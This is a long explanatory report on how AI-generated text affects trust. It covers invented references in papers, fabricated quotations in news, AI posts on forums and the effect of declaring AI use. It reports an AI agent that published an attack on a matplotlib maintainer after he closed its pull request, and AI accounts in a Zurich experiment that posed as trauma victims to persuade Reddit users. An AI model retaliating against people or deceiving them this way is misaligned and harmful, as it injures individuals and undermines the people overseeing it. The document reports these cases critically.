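According to Columbia Nursing, where Topaz works, other papers have already cited some of the invented references, and some appear in systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies to guide medical treatment. At the time of the *Lancet* audit, publishers had not corrected or retracted 98.4% of the affected papers.

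Editors disagree about whether to retract papers with invented references. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, would retract a paper for even one, because authors are responsible for everything in it. Topaz would retract a paper only if the invented references are central to its conclusions, and would otherwise publish a correction. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were invented, and those probably were central. His approach avoids retracting a sound experiment because of one invented reference in the introduction, but Bauchner and Rivara's would give authors a much stronger reason to check their references.

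### Whether invented references are disappearing

On 28 November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". The newest AI models provide good evidence for this. When researchers asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews in 2023, 55% of its references were fake. Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the test with the same requests in *The shelf life of LLM findings* and found that two recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, rarely invented references, though some other models still did.

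Topaz and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion in September. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply the missing reference. The models invented 55.4% of their answers. Among the five models released in 2026, the share was 35.3%.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The newest model Topaz and colleagues tested dates from May 2026, while Queen and Zou's panel ran to September. A model writing a literature review can also choose familiar papers, but filling a particular gap may require an obscure one. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was itself made up, so some of the claims the models had to support may never have had a real source. Topaz and colleagues also turned off web search, which many people's chatbots now use.

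A model can avoid inventing references by refusing to answer. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the requests and invented references in 10.2% of its responses, counting refusals, which was the lowest share of any model. But about a fifth of the answers it did give still contained invented references.

Models can also cite real papers incorrectly. When the models named a real paper with a working identifier, they gave the right journal 97% of the time but the right authors only 52% of the time. They usually got the first author right and invented the others. If better models invent fewer titles, these errors may become a larger share of the errors that remain, and an audit that searches only for titles will miss them. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or biased references to real papers are the bigger problem,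 since nobody can yet detect them at scale.

Newer models haven't always been more accurate. CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test of eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 requests for legal documents. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, a higher rate than some earlier models. Newer models also supplied more citations per document, so a lower error rate may not mean fewer false citations for users to find.

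The headline is therefore plausible for the best recent models but not yet for published papers. The *Lancet* audit ended in February 2026, and Zhao and colleagues' data ended in August 2025, so neither can show an improvement from models released later. Papers also take months to reach print, and some authors will keep using older or smaller models. Topaz also points out that better AI doesn't remove the invented references already in the literature.

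### An AI agent's attack and a retracted news story

In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request. The project's maintainers had reserved the task for human newcomers, and they wanted a person who understood the change to take responsibility for every contribution.

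The agent responded by publishing a blog post that attacked Shambaugh by name, which he describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026). The agent had searched his past work for evidence of hypocrisy, and it blamed his decision on insecurity and prejudice against AI. He could laugh at the post, but he worried about how such an attack might affect someone with more to hide, and what an employer's AI might conclude if it found the post when searching his name. The agent later published an apology. An anonymous person who said they ran the agent told Shambaugh that they hadn't ordered the attack or read the post before it went online.

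On 13 February, the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about the dispute. It attributed several quotations to Shambaugh that he had never said or written. Nobody from Ars had contacted him. His website blocks AI programs from reading its pages, so he guessed that a chatbot had failed to open his post and made up plausible quotations instead.

Ars withdrew the article. Two days later its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, confirmed in an editor's note that an AI tool had generated the quotations, and called this a serious failure of the site's standards. Ars already prohibited generated material unless it was clearly labelled and shown as a demonstration. Fisher apologised to readers and to Shambaugh, and wrote that a staff review of recent work had found no other cases. One of the article's two reporters took responsibility. He said that while working ill, he had used AI tools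 to extract quotations from Shambaugh's post and hadn't compared them with the original. He also said people had written the rest of the article.

Shambaugh was misrepresented twice within a few days, the second time by professionals trying to report accurately on the first. Unlike the agent's blog, Ars at least had an editor who could retract the article and apologise.

Some publishers seem not to check anything. In Techdirt's *hallucinations* archive, Josh Richman lists five nonexistent experts whom a site called News-USA Today quoted within two months in 2026 as members of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Readers who know nothing about the group can't easily tell that the experts are invented, and may trust their made-up opinions as those of a respected organisation.

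### What a label or a check would have prevented

A label saying that Copilot had formatted the references in the *PNAS* commentary would have left most of them false, although it might have led an alert reviewer to look at them more closely. Checking the references would have solved the problem even without a label. Similarly, the Ars Technica article harmed Shambaugh by attributing to him words he hadn't said, and comparing the quotations with his post would have exposed them in minutes. Concealment may still have contributed, because an editor who knew how the reporter had collected the quotations would have had a reason to ask for that comparison.

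The agent's attack on Shambaugh was openly AI-generated, since the agent's website identified it as an AI. The attack still harmed Shambaugh, and by the operator's account, nobody read it before publication. The operator's name, unlike the use of AI, stayed hidden, which made it harder to hold anyone responsible.

Opinion pieces are the best example of concealment alone doing harm. People read a senator's article partly to learn how the senator thinks, so if a chatbot supplied the argument, the article misleads them even when every fact is correct. Politicians used ghostwriters long before AI, so readers may have been misled in this way for years. But a ghostwriter usually works from the politician's instructions, while a chatbot can produce an entire argument from a one-line prompt.

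An undisclosed AI-generated peer review can mislead both the editor and the paper's readers. The editor believes an expert has assessed the paper and will give the report more weight than a chatbot's opinion deserves. If the reviewer never read the paper, readers are relying on a check that didn't happen. Disclosure would help a great deal, because the editor could then look for another reviewer.

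### Whether readers trust news and science less

Surveys show that people worry about AI in the news, but this doesn't show that their trust has fallen. For its *Digital News Report 2025*, the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford, surveyed nearly 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories. Respondents expected AI to make news cheaper to produce and more up to date but less trustworthy, with pessimists about trustworthiness outnumbering optimists by 18 percentage points. Yet 40% said they trusted most news most of the time, the same share as in the two previous years. Generated articles had spread widely in that time with no visible effect on the overall figure.

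In the United States, the share of adults with at least some trust in information from national news organisations fell from 76% in 2016 to 67% in March 2025 and 56% that autumn, according to the Pew Research Center. The decline began years before ChatGPT, and Pew's question didn't mention AI. A change in politics could explain the steep 11-point drop in 2025 at least as well as a change in how newspapers write. Most readers also couldn't have reacted to the generated articles that Russell and colleagues found, because hardly anyone had told them the articles were generated.

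In a June 2025 Pew survey, about three-quarters of Americans said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text, and 53% weren't confident that they could. This is good evidence that people want to know, but it doesn't establish that they read less news, or believe less of it, because they can't tell.

In Pew's surveys, by contrast, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in autumn 2023, then recovered slightly to 76% a year later. Most of that fall came before AI models were in wide use. The autumn 2024 survey was also too early to measure any reaction to the audits of invented references, which researchers published in 2026.

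Specialists may lose trust before the public does, because they are the ones who find the false references. An anonymous commenter on Retraction Watch's report of the *Lancet* audit wrote that they came across false references every week as a peer reviewer, and kept private lists of authors and journals they no longer trusted. One comment can't establish how common this is, but it describes a change in behaviour, which the opinion polls don't measure.

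An editor's response afterwards can also affect trust. *Disability Studies Quarterly* retracted an article that had falsely cited six scholars, and its editor wrote to apologise to them. In Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026), one of the six, Sarah Richardson of Harvard University, praised the editor's care. She suspected that most invented references to people's work are never discovered.

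## Whether suspicion spreads to honest writers in online discussion

Sarah Richardson could tell at once that she had never written what the article cited, but people who read a forum post usually have nothing to check. They assume that a person wrote it, holds the view or had the experience described, and will answer objections. Generated posts can break these assumptions even when everything in them is correct. They may also harm people who write every word themselves, if readers start to doubt any stranger who writes well. There is good evidence that readers suspect the wrong people, but much less that they are leaving forums because of it.

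### What moderators say their forums lose

Volunteers moderate Reddit's many thousands of forums, called subreddits, and each subreddit has its own rules. In summer 2023, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed 15 of these moderators, who together ran more than 100 subreddits, for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023). They chose subreddits that restrict AI, so the interviews explain what worries moderators there but not how common those worries are.

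Nine of the 15 moderators complained that generated posts were bad. Moderators of r/AskHistorians, where volunteers answer questions about history, had seen answers with fake citations, and one feared that these would undermine trust in the forum. Better models could fix that problem. Ten moderators also objected that their forums exist for people to talk to each other, and better models wouldn't resolve that objection. On r/changemyview, members post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. One of its moderators pointed out that nobody can change a member's view if the member has posted an opinion generated by ChatGPT instead of their own.

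A moderator of a political subreddit said that the possibility of AI use led users to accuse each other of it, which the moderator considered a form of incivility. Moderators of r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask for simple explanations, worried about banning someone who had never used AI, so they sometimes watched an account for a while first.

### The University of Zurich experiment

In the clearest case of concealment, University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview between November 2024 and March 2025 to test how well AI could change people's minds in real arguments. For each discussion, AI models wrote 16 possible replies, another model compared them, and the best one was posted after a random delay, according to Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*. In one version of the experiment, a model first read the other person's old posts and guessed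 their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers told this model in its instructions that the users had given informed consent, although they had not.

The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the 1,532 that the moderators later released with Reddit's permission. In 42.9% of them, the account claimed a personal identity or experience. Accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Almost 65% of the comments appealed to personal experience, while only 3.9% appealed to a qualification. Readers can't check a stranger's personal experience the way they can look up a cited study.

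The researchers said they had read every comment before posting to make sure it wasn't harmful. The case therefore separates concealment from lack of review more clearly than most. Review could not make an invented survivor's story true. A label would have removed the deception, which the researchers acknowledged when they said disclosure would have made the study unfeasible.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators announced it on the forum on 26 April. The announcement drew about 1,500 comments, some of which discussed trust, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but maintained that the question was important enough to justify it. The moderators replied that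 they often help researchers who ask first, and that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anybody.

The university at first defended the project, in a response that the moderators published, calling the risks minimal and saying that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to the value of the insights. It had given the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The university then told 404 Media that the researchers had decided not to publish, and that its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand. The committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and obey the platform's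 rules, but its advice wasn't binding. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that the profiling of users concerned her, though she hadn't yet opened a formal investigation.

Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell, asked whether people on r/changemyview would still trust that they weren't arguing with bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. The released comments show what the accounts wrote but not who stopped posting afterwards, so they can't settle either question. One Retraction Watch reader wrote in effect that the experiment had broken only misplaced trust. Another replied that if AI were common, they would become impossible to persuade online, because they change their mind only when they feel they are talking to a person. By O'Neill's standard of trusting the trustworthy, the first reader would be right if most Reddit accounts were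 already bots.

### How much generated text forums contain

*Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) reports that generated comments were rare overall in 51 large subreddits between 2022 and 2024. The researchers ran a detector over nine million long comments. The share it flagged peaked at 8.5% in r/teenagers in February 2023, but in discussion forums, including r/changemyview, it never exceeded 1.3% in any month. The true share was higher, because the researchers ignored short comments and counted only those the detector was almost certain about. The Zurich accounts were active during the last two months of this period, which shows that a low share does little to protect a forum from a determined group.

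More recently, Pangram, an AI-detection company, analysed about a million posts that users of its browser extension had scrolled past on five platforms. It found that about a quarter of posts longer than 250 words were AI-generated. The share was 41% on LinkedIn, but 98% of replies on Reddit were human-written, according to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* explains that the posts came only from users who had agreed to share their data. People who install an AI detector may read different things from everyone else. Pangram also profits if the problem looks large, which makes its low figure for Reddit replies more convincing.

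Generated text is more common on the web as a whole. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of web pages contained generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 27.5% on the sites with the fewest important links to them, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6% on the most central ones. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026) reports a much lower figure from the Pew Research Center, one page in ten. Pew looked for pages that AI had written or substantially edited and relied on one detector, while Visokay and colleagues also allowed for generated pages that detectors miss. On either estimate, people who have learned to expect generated text elsewhere could easily expect it in a forum that has little of it.

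### Whether people can recognise generated text

*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) recounts six experiments in which Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked more than 4,600 participants to tell AI-generated self-descriptions from human ones on professional, hospitality and dating profiles. The participants couldn't do it reliably. They shared mistaken rules of thumb, such as that a person would write "I", use contractions and mention family, all of which a model can easily do. The Zurich accounts wrote about themselves constantly, and the researchers' unpublished draft reported that no user had voiced a suspicion that AI was writing the accounts' comments.

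These experiments date from 2023 and used short texts from strangers. Moderators have more evidence. Twelve of the 15 whom Lloyd and colleagues interviewed looked for telltale wording, and six also checked the account's history, where a sudden change of style can suggest AI use. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) concludes that groups may do better than individuals, based on r/RealOrAI, a subreddit whose members discuss whether something is generated. Still, most of the interviewed moderators were confident in their methods though they had no way to count their mistakes, and one had tried a detector that flagged every poem as AI.

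If generated posts are rare, even a reader who is fairly good at spotting them can accuse mostly innocent people. Suppose a reader spots 60% of generated posts and wrongly suspects 20% of human ones, which is better than Jakesch's participants did. These two rates are invented, but the shares of generated posts come from Pangram.

| | Generated posts per 1,000 | Generated posts suspected | Human posts suspected | Share of suspicions that are wrong |
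|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies on Reddit | 20 | 12 | 196 | 94% |
| Long posts on LinkedIn | 410 | 246 | 118 | 32% |

A reader who judges posts the same way on both sites will usually be right when they suspect a LinkedIn post is AI-generated, but almost always wrong when they suspect a Reddit post. Accusations in a forum are therefore poor evidence of how much AI-generated text it contains.

### Whether honest writers come under suspicion

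Some accusations of AI authorship are certainly false. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines online reviews that accuse books of being AI-generated. One reviewer said in 2024 that AI had written most of a book from 2018, and another said in 2025 that a book from 2019 read as if someone had copied it from ChatGPT. ChatGPT didn't exist when either book came out. The reviewers seem to have used "AI-generated" to mean dull and repetitive. But these were two of only 38 reviews that the researchers' software flagged, and some of the other accusations looked well founded. Several reviewers independently suspected the same gardening books and pointed to an author who didn't seem to exist.

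In a 2019 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues showed people real Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans. Participants trusted hosts less if they believed AI had written the profile, but only when they thought they were seeing a mix of human-written and AI-generated profiles. Those who thought all the profiles were generated trusted the hosts about as much as those who thought none were. The researchers called this the replicant effect, after the artificial humans in *Blade Runner*.

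The conditions for this effect exist in any forum whose members know that human and AI-generated posts are mixed together. But participants in the experiment lost trust only in the hosts they suspected, so it does not show that suspicion spreads to everybody. The result may also depend on what people are judging. In a larger experiment by Li and Yang in 2024, labelling text as AI-generated had no significant effect on how accurate or credible people found it. A label may matter more on a host's profile, where readers are deciding whether to stay in a stranger's home, than on a factual claim.

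If suspicion is based on style, it will affect some writers more than others. Lloyd and colleagues cite research in which people suspected some social groups of using AI more often than others, and they warn that moderators' rules of thumb could hurt newcomers and people writing in a second language. Three of their interviewees saw AI as a real help to such writers. A moderator of r/AskHistorians had no objection to an expert on German history who wrote an answer in German and had ChatGPT translate it. But a reader who sees only the English may not be able to tell this expert from someone who had ChatGPT answer the question.

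### What forums have done about it

Forums have been much stricter than software projects. In *AI Rules?*, Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024) compared the rules of 227,737 subreddits in July 2023 and November 2024. The share with a rule about AI rose from 0.6% to 1.2%, and from 8.4% to 17.1% among the largest 1% of subreddits. In a wider set of 4,458 such rules, 55% banned AI outright, 24% banned some uses, and 18% asked for disclosure. More than four-fifths of the software policies that Hora and colleagues studied permit AI in code. Part of the difference is that nearly half of the Reddit rules concern images. Maintainers can also test a patch by running it, whereas the value of a forum post often depends on who wrote it.

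r/CryptoCurrency tried disclosure first. It let people write parts of their posts with AI if they said so, but many didn't, the quality fell, and the members voted for a ban.

The rules of larger sites reflect what their readers rely on. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, banned ChatGPT answers in December 2022, within days of its release, because they looked good but were too often wrong, and were quick to produce. Hacker News, a technology discussion site, banned generated and AI-edited comments in 2026 on the grounds that the site is for conversation between humans, regardless of whether the comments are accurate.

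Wikipedia's readers seldom know or care who wrote an article, since every claim is supposed to have a source. Its first strict rule therefore targeted unreviewed AI output. From August 2025, administrators of the English edition could immediately delete a page that showed clear signs of it, such as a chatbot's message to its user or references to works that don't exist. In March 2026, the edition banned editors from using AI to generate or rewrite articles, except to make light corrections to their own writing or to produce translations that they check. Under the policy, style alone isn't enough to justify a penalty, because some people naturally write like an AI model. Few forums have a written rule that protects honest writers in this way.

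In March 2025, LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, adopted a policy that let people write with AI if they added substantial value, verified what they posted and took responsibility for it. The policy suggested spending at least a minute on every 50 words, or 20 minutes on a 1,000-word post. This was meant to restore some of the effort that used to separate careful writers from careless ones, but readers can't see whether an author spent that time.

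r/opensource, Reddit's general forum for open-source software, adopted some of the harshest rules in October 2026. It no longer accepts projects that use AI, that AI has built or that people are meant to use with AI, according to Zorz (2026), in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*. People may now present a project only if it is at least a year old and has an existing community and roughly three or more contributors. They also need a Reddit account of the same age with a substantial record. Anyone who tries to post and then asks for an exception gets a permanent ban, because the moderators estimated that they would otherwise receive 20 such requests a day.

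These rules exclude people who don't use AI, and being honest about it doesn't exempt them. One developer had maintained a package for nine years without using AI, and more than 300 people had starred it on GitHub, but it no longer qualified because nobody else had contributed. The moderator who announced the rules told people who don't speak English to find another community, because the moderators couldn't distinguish AI-written text from AI-translated text. Another moderator publicly disagreed with this, "especially so with how it was said". When asked how the team would separate AI-built projects from those that only use AI to look for bugs, the first moderator replied that there was no objective way to do it.

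It is hard to tell whether such bans work. Seven of the 15 moderators whom Lloyd and colleagues interviewed thought generated posts became less common after their forum made a rule. But people who kept posting them may have become better at hiding their use of AI, and a moderator of r/news said "there has to be a lot that we're missing". The same researchers cite a study in which Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, got fewer and worse questions and answers after banning AI. If that is right, the ban drove away some useful contributors along with the careless ones.

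### Whether people are leaving

Stack Exchange lost visitors and questions after ChatGPT appeared, but the researchers who measured this attribute it mainly to convenience, since a chatbot could answer simple questions faster than a stranger. One of these studies found no such fall in comparable subreddits, perhaps because people also go there for company. A newer study, *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026), also found no decline, so people who ask for help on Reddit evidently still expect to get it. The study scored 223,775 comments with two detectors and found no sign that generated answers had built up faster in forums where people seek information than in other forums.

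Readers don't avoid generated posts either. La Cava and colleagues found that generated comments on Reddit received about as many votes as human ones, and occasionally more. LinkedIn posts with more AI writing drew more engagement, according to *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026), which covers 995,629 posts from June 2025 to February 2026. Readers may not mind AI writing, or they may not notice it. Engagement is also weak evidence of trust, because people can like a post without believing it.

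There is only anecdotal evidence that people leave online discussions because they no longer believe they are talking to humans. The Retraction Watch reader who expected to become unpersuadable was making a prediction. A moderator of a video-game subreddit told Lloyd and colleagues that low-effort posts discourage people who want to share their own work, but had no figures. People who stop posting rarely explain why, so even a large loss of this kind would be hard to distinguish from people leaving out of boredom.

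### Donald Knuth stops reading error reports

Honest readers can be ignored even when no one suspects them. Donald Knuth, a Stanford computer scientist and the author of *The Art of Computer Programming*, has welcomed reports of errors in his books for more than fifty years and verifies each one himself. In *Moratorium*, Knuth (2026) writes that AI has made his readers so productive that reports now arrive much faster than he can read them. He will not look at any report sent after 25 November 2026 until he has posted an updated list of known errors for that book.

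Knuth looked at a random sample of the error reports and found that the vast majority of recent ones repeated what somebody else had already sent. He doesn't complain that the reports are wrong. Each sender may have been careful and correct, but none of them could see the others' reports. The updated lists should help, because readers will be able to check whether an error is new. Until then, a person who finds a new mistake by hand has to wait along with everyone who asked a chatbot to look for one.

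In *Recent News* (2026), Knuth thanks a reader who used Claude to find a serious bug in one of his old programs, and praises several mathematical results that people reached with AI's help. On the same page, he says that nobody has reported errors in some of his most difficult exercises, and he fears that this is because nobody has checked them. He asks readers to write to him if they have studied one of these exercises very carefully and believe it is entirely correct. Knuth can confirm a reported error by looking at the page, but he can't confirm that somebody read an exercise with care and found nothing wrong, and a chatbot can now write a letter claiming to have done so.

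## Whether declaring AI use costs the author trust

In most experiments, participants rate people who disclose using AI as less trustworthy or less competent than people who appear to have done the same work without it. Declarations are meant to help reviewers and readers, but people have less reason to make them if disclosure makes others trust them less. The penalty isn't universal. Donald Knuth thanked the reader who had used Claude to find a bug in his program, and engineers at Microsoft, nearly all of whom use AI to write code, didn't rate authors detectably lower for saying they had used it.

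### Thirteen experiments on admitting to AI use

The best-known evidence comes from thirteen preregistered experiments, in which the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data. The 5,000 or more participants included students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors (Schilke and Reimann, 2025, *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility*). In every experiment, trust fell when someone disclosed using AI. For example, students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less if their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed using it 20% less (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*).

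Trust fell even when people said that AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had reviewed what the AI produced. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) notes that it also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The drop was slightly smaller among participants with a favourable view of technology. Trust fell most when somebody else exposed the AI use, for example with a detector.

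In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann examined why disclosing AI use lowers trust. They analysed people's written comments about AI use, then tested the explanation in an experiment with an invented scenario. Disclosure made a person's way of working seem less typical, which made the person seem less committed to the job. That in turn made them seem less authentic, as if the work no longer reflected their own judgement, and people trusted them less.

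If this explanation is right, the penalty should shrink wherever AI use becomes typical. Schilke and Reimann wrote in 2025 that nobody yet knew whether it would. People may also react less strongly to a colleague whose work they have seen for years than to a stranger in a scenario.

### Code review at a Chinese company and at Microsoft

Researchers can test the penalty more cleanly with software, by showing different reviewers identical code. In an experiment at a large Chinese technology company, 1,026 engineers each rated a piece of Python code and its supposed author. Reviewers who read that the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025, *Research*), at 6.18 rather than 6.80 on an 11-point scale (Çıtak, 2025, *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*).

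Researchers often express such a gap as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings vary. Here *d* was −0.31, so the loss was a little under a third of the standard deviation, which was about two points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating from the group without AI would be higher than one from the AI group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if disclosure made no difference. The effect on any one review is modest, but it could matter to someone whose colleagues review their work every day.

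The reviewers rated the code itself about the same in both conditions, with averages of 7.02 and 6.90, a difference that chance could easily explain. Giving the author less credit for equally good code is partly reasonable, because code written with a model's help is weaker evidence of the author's own ability.

The difference between men and women is harder to defend. Reviewers took 0.41 points off male authors for using AI and 0.83 off female authors. Male reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves were the harshest, taking 1.79 points off women who used it. Reviewers assumed that women had contributed less of the AI-assisted code than men had, but this didn't fully explain the gap. Fortune (2026) describes a similar result for an AI-assisted CV, which raised doubts about the candidate's competence twice as often under a woman's name as under a man's.

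The reviewers' own experience with AI mattered even more. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports a *d* of −0.46 among engineers who hadn't adopted AI and −0.02 among those who had. Practically all of the average loss therefore came from people who didn't use AI. But people who already thought well of AI were probably more likely to adopt it, so the comparison can't show that using AI changed their minds.

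Butler and colleagues ran an experiment with 447 Microsoft engineers in October and November 2025. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, supposedly from four different authors. The software randomly assigned each piece a very junior or very senior author and a commit message ending with either "AI was used to assist with code generation" or "No AI was used in generating the code".

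| | Chinese company | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers in the experiment | 1,026 | 447 |
| Use of AI | 41% of the company's engineers had tried its AI assistant within a year | 97.8% of participants used AI to write code |
| What each engineer judged | One piece of code | Four pieces, two of them labelled as AI-assisted |
| Effect of AI use on the author's rated competence, in the Microsoft study's units | About −0.28 | −0.034 |
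| Effect of AI use on the rating of the code | None detected | None detected |

The units are roughly standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval for the Microsoft result, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, is −0.130 to 0.061. This interval includes zero and excludes a penalty as large as the Chinese company's, but it includes penalties up to almost half that size.

The Microsoft engineers did mark down junior authors. For identical code, they rated the author's competence 0.178 higher and the code 0.148 higher when the author was senior. They found junior authors' code less readable and less secure, and thought junior authors more likely to give up easily. Seniority didn't affect how many comments the engineers left or whether they would recommend the author for a job.

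This bias makes the lack of a penalty for declaring AI use more believable, because it shows the experiment could detect a fairly small effect of information about the author. It also suggests that a newcomer may lose more trust by being visibly new than by admitting to AI use. However, the two authors' job titles were at opposite extremes of seniority, so a smaller difference in rank might matter less.

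The experiment has several weaknesses. It involved a single company, which sells AI coding tools, so its engineers might have been reluctant to judge anyone harshly for using AI. Butler and colleagues didn't preregister it. Each engineer also saw both authors who used AI and authors who didn't, and could have guessed what the researchers were testing and tried to be fair, whereas reviewers at the Chinese company saw only one author.

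The most serious weakness is that the researchers did not check whether each engineer had noticed the sentence about AI. Some clearly had, since 28 of 238 written comments on AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the other code. But when the survey asked for the author's job level, only 48.1% of answers matched the title on the screen. The researchers think many engineers gave their own estimate of the author's level instead of repeating the title, which is plausible because they tended to give higher levels when they rated the code better. Others may have paid little attention.

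If the AI sentence affected only the engineers who noticed it, and fewer than about 46% did, those engineers could have imposed a penalty as large as the one found at the Chinese company and the average would still fall within the interval. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this sentence did little harm at Microsoft, but weaker evidence about how engineers respond when they know for certain that an author used AI.

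### Labels on news and social media posts

A label disclosing AI use can affect readers even when the AI's writing does not. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, an experiment from November 2026, found no general loss of trust in AI-altered posts without labels. If readers trust such a post less once it is labeled, they are probably reacting to learning how the author wrote it, since the words are the same.

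Labels don't always change what readers believe, and a reader can think less of an author and still accept the argument. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested public policy messages on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. The messages shifted opinions by almost ten points whether the label named AI or a human expert as the author, and most participants believed the label, as Hedrih (2026) explains in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*.

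Labels on images had a clearer effect. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve invented posts, half with real news photographs and half with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and asked whether each event had really happened. An "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the event by 0.27 standard deviations, and a "Misleading" label lowered it by almost the same amount. This mostly made participants' judgments more accurate, because the labelled images were false or altered.

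The loss of trust is harmful when the information is true. Lin and Zhang tested science posts on 433 people in 2026 and found that an AI label made correct posts less credible and false posts more credible, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*. The label appeared in red at the top, and it was accurate because an AI model had written all of the posts.

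An older experiment shows that readers can suspect AI use even when the author hasn't declared any. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same article with either a real photograph or an AI-generated image. Many who saw the real photograph thought it was AI-generated. Those who did were about ten percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter and rated the outlet lower by a similar amount. Labels slightly reduced these differences. But the researchers randomly assigned the images, not people's beliefs about them, so readers who already disliked the outlet may have been quicker to suspect AI.

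Labels can also change how people see unlabelled content. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiment, people who had seen some labels found unlabelled images slightly more authentic, by 0.057 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the labels' direct effect. The increase was clear for real photographs, but for unlabelled AI images it was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Two other studies found more worrying versions of this effect. In two experiments covering 11,044 people, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), people who saw labels on AI images were more likely to believe misleading claims illustrated with human-made pictures. They may have assumed that the platform would label anything false, although an AI label doesn't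 indicate whether a claim is true.

Platforms don't label AI-generated content reliably enough for anyone to infer much from a missing label. LeeYouk cites an audit in which Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube labelled only 61% of test uploads that carried standard AI markers. Most of this research concerns images. The studies don't establish that readers who see one declared AI-assisted post in a forum trust the undeclared ones slightly more, though this is possible.

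### Whether it helps to say that a person checked the work

In surveys by Trusting News, a project that works with newsrooms, 94% of more than 6,000 respondents wanted newsrooms to disclose AI use, and 92% wanted to know that a person had vetted the information, according to The Journalist's Resource. Several newsrooms recruited respondents through notices on their own websites, so people with strong opinions were probably more likely to answer.

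Telling readers that AI was used doesn't seem to make them more trusting. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes a trade-off between readers' desire for transparency and their trust in AI-assisted news. Its 40 participants read political and lifestyle stories with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed disclosure, which also described human oversight and editorial accountability, reduced trust and subscriptions.

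The experiment had only 40 participants, so it could easily have missed a small effect of the one-line disclosure. It also can't show that the statement about human oversight reduced trust, because the detailed disclosure was longer and contained several other statements. The Arizona experiments tested human review more directly and found that mentioning it didn't prevent the loss of trust. Neither result shows that the statement is useless, because trust might have fallen further without it.

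Such a label may do little for trust because a careless person can add it as easily as a careful one, as with a signature on a patch. A specific account of the checks might be more convincing, but experiments have mostly tested general assurances. LeeYouk showed 15 viewers posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran, some with detailed records of how the creator had used AI. Viewers valued the records but didn't consistently trust the content more. That is sensible, since an honest account of how someone made a picture doesn't prove that the event happened.

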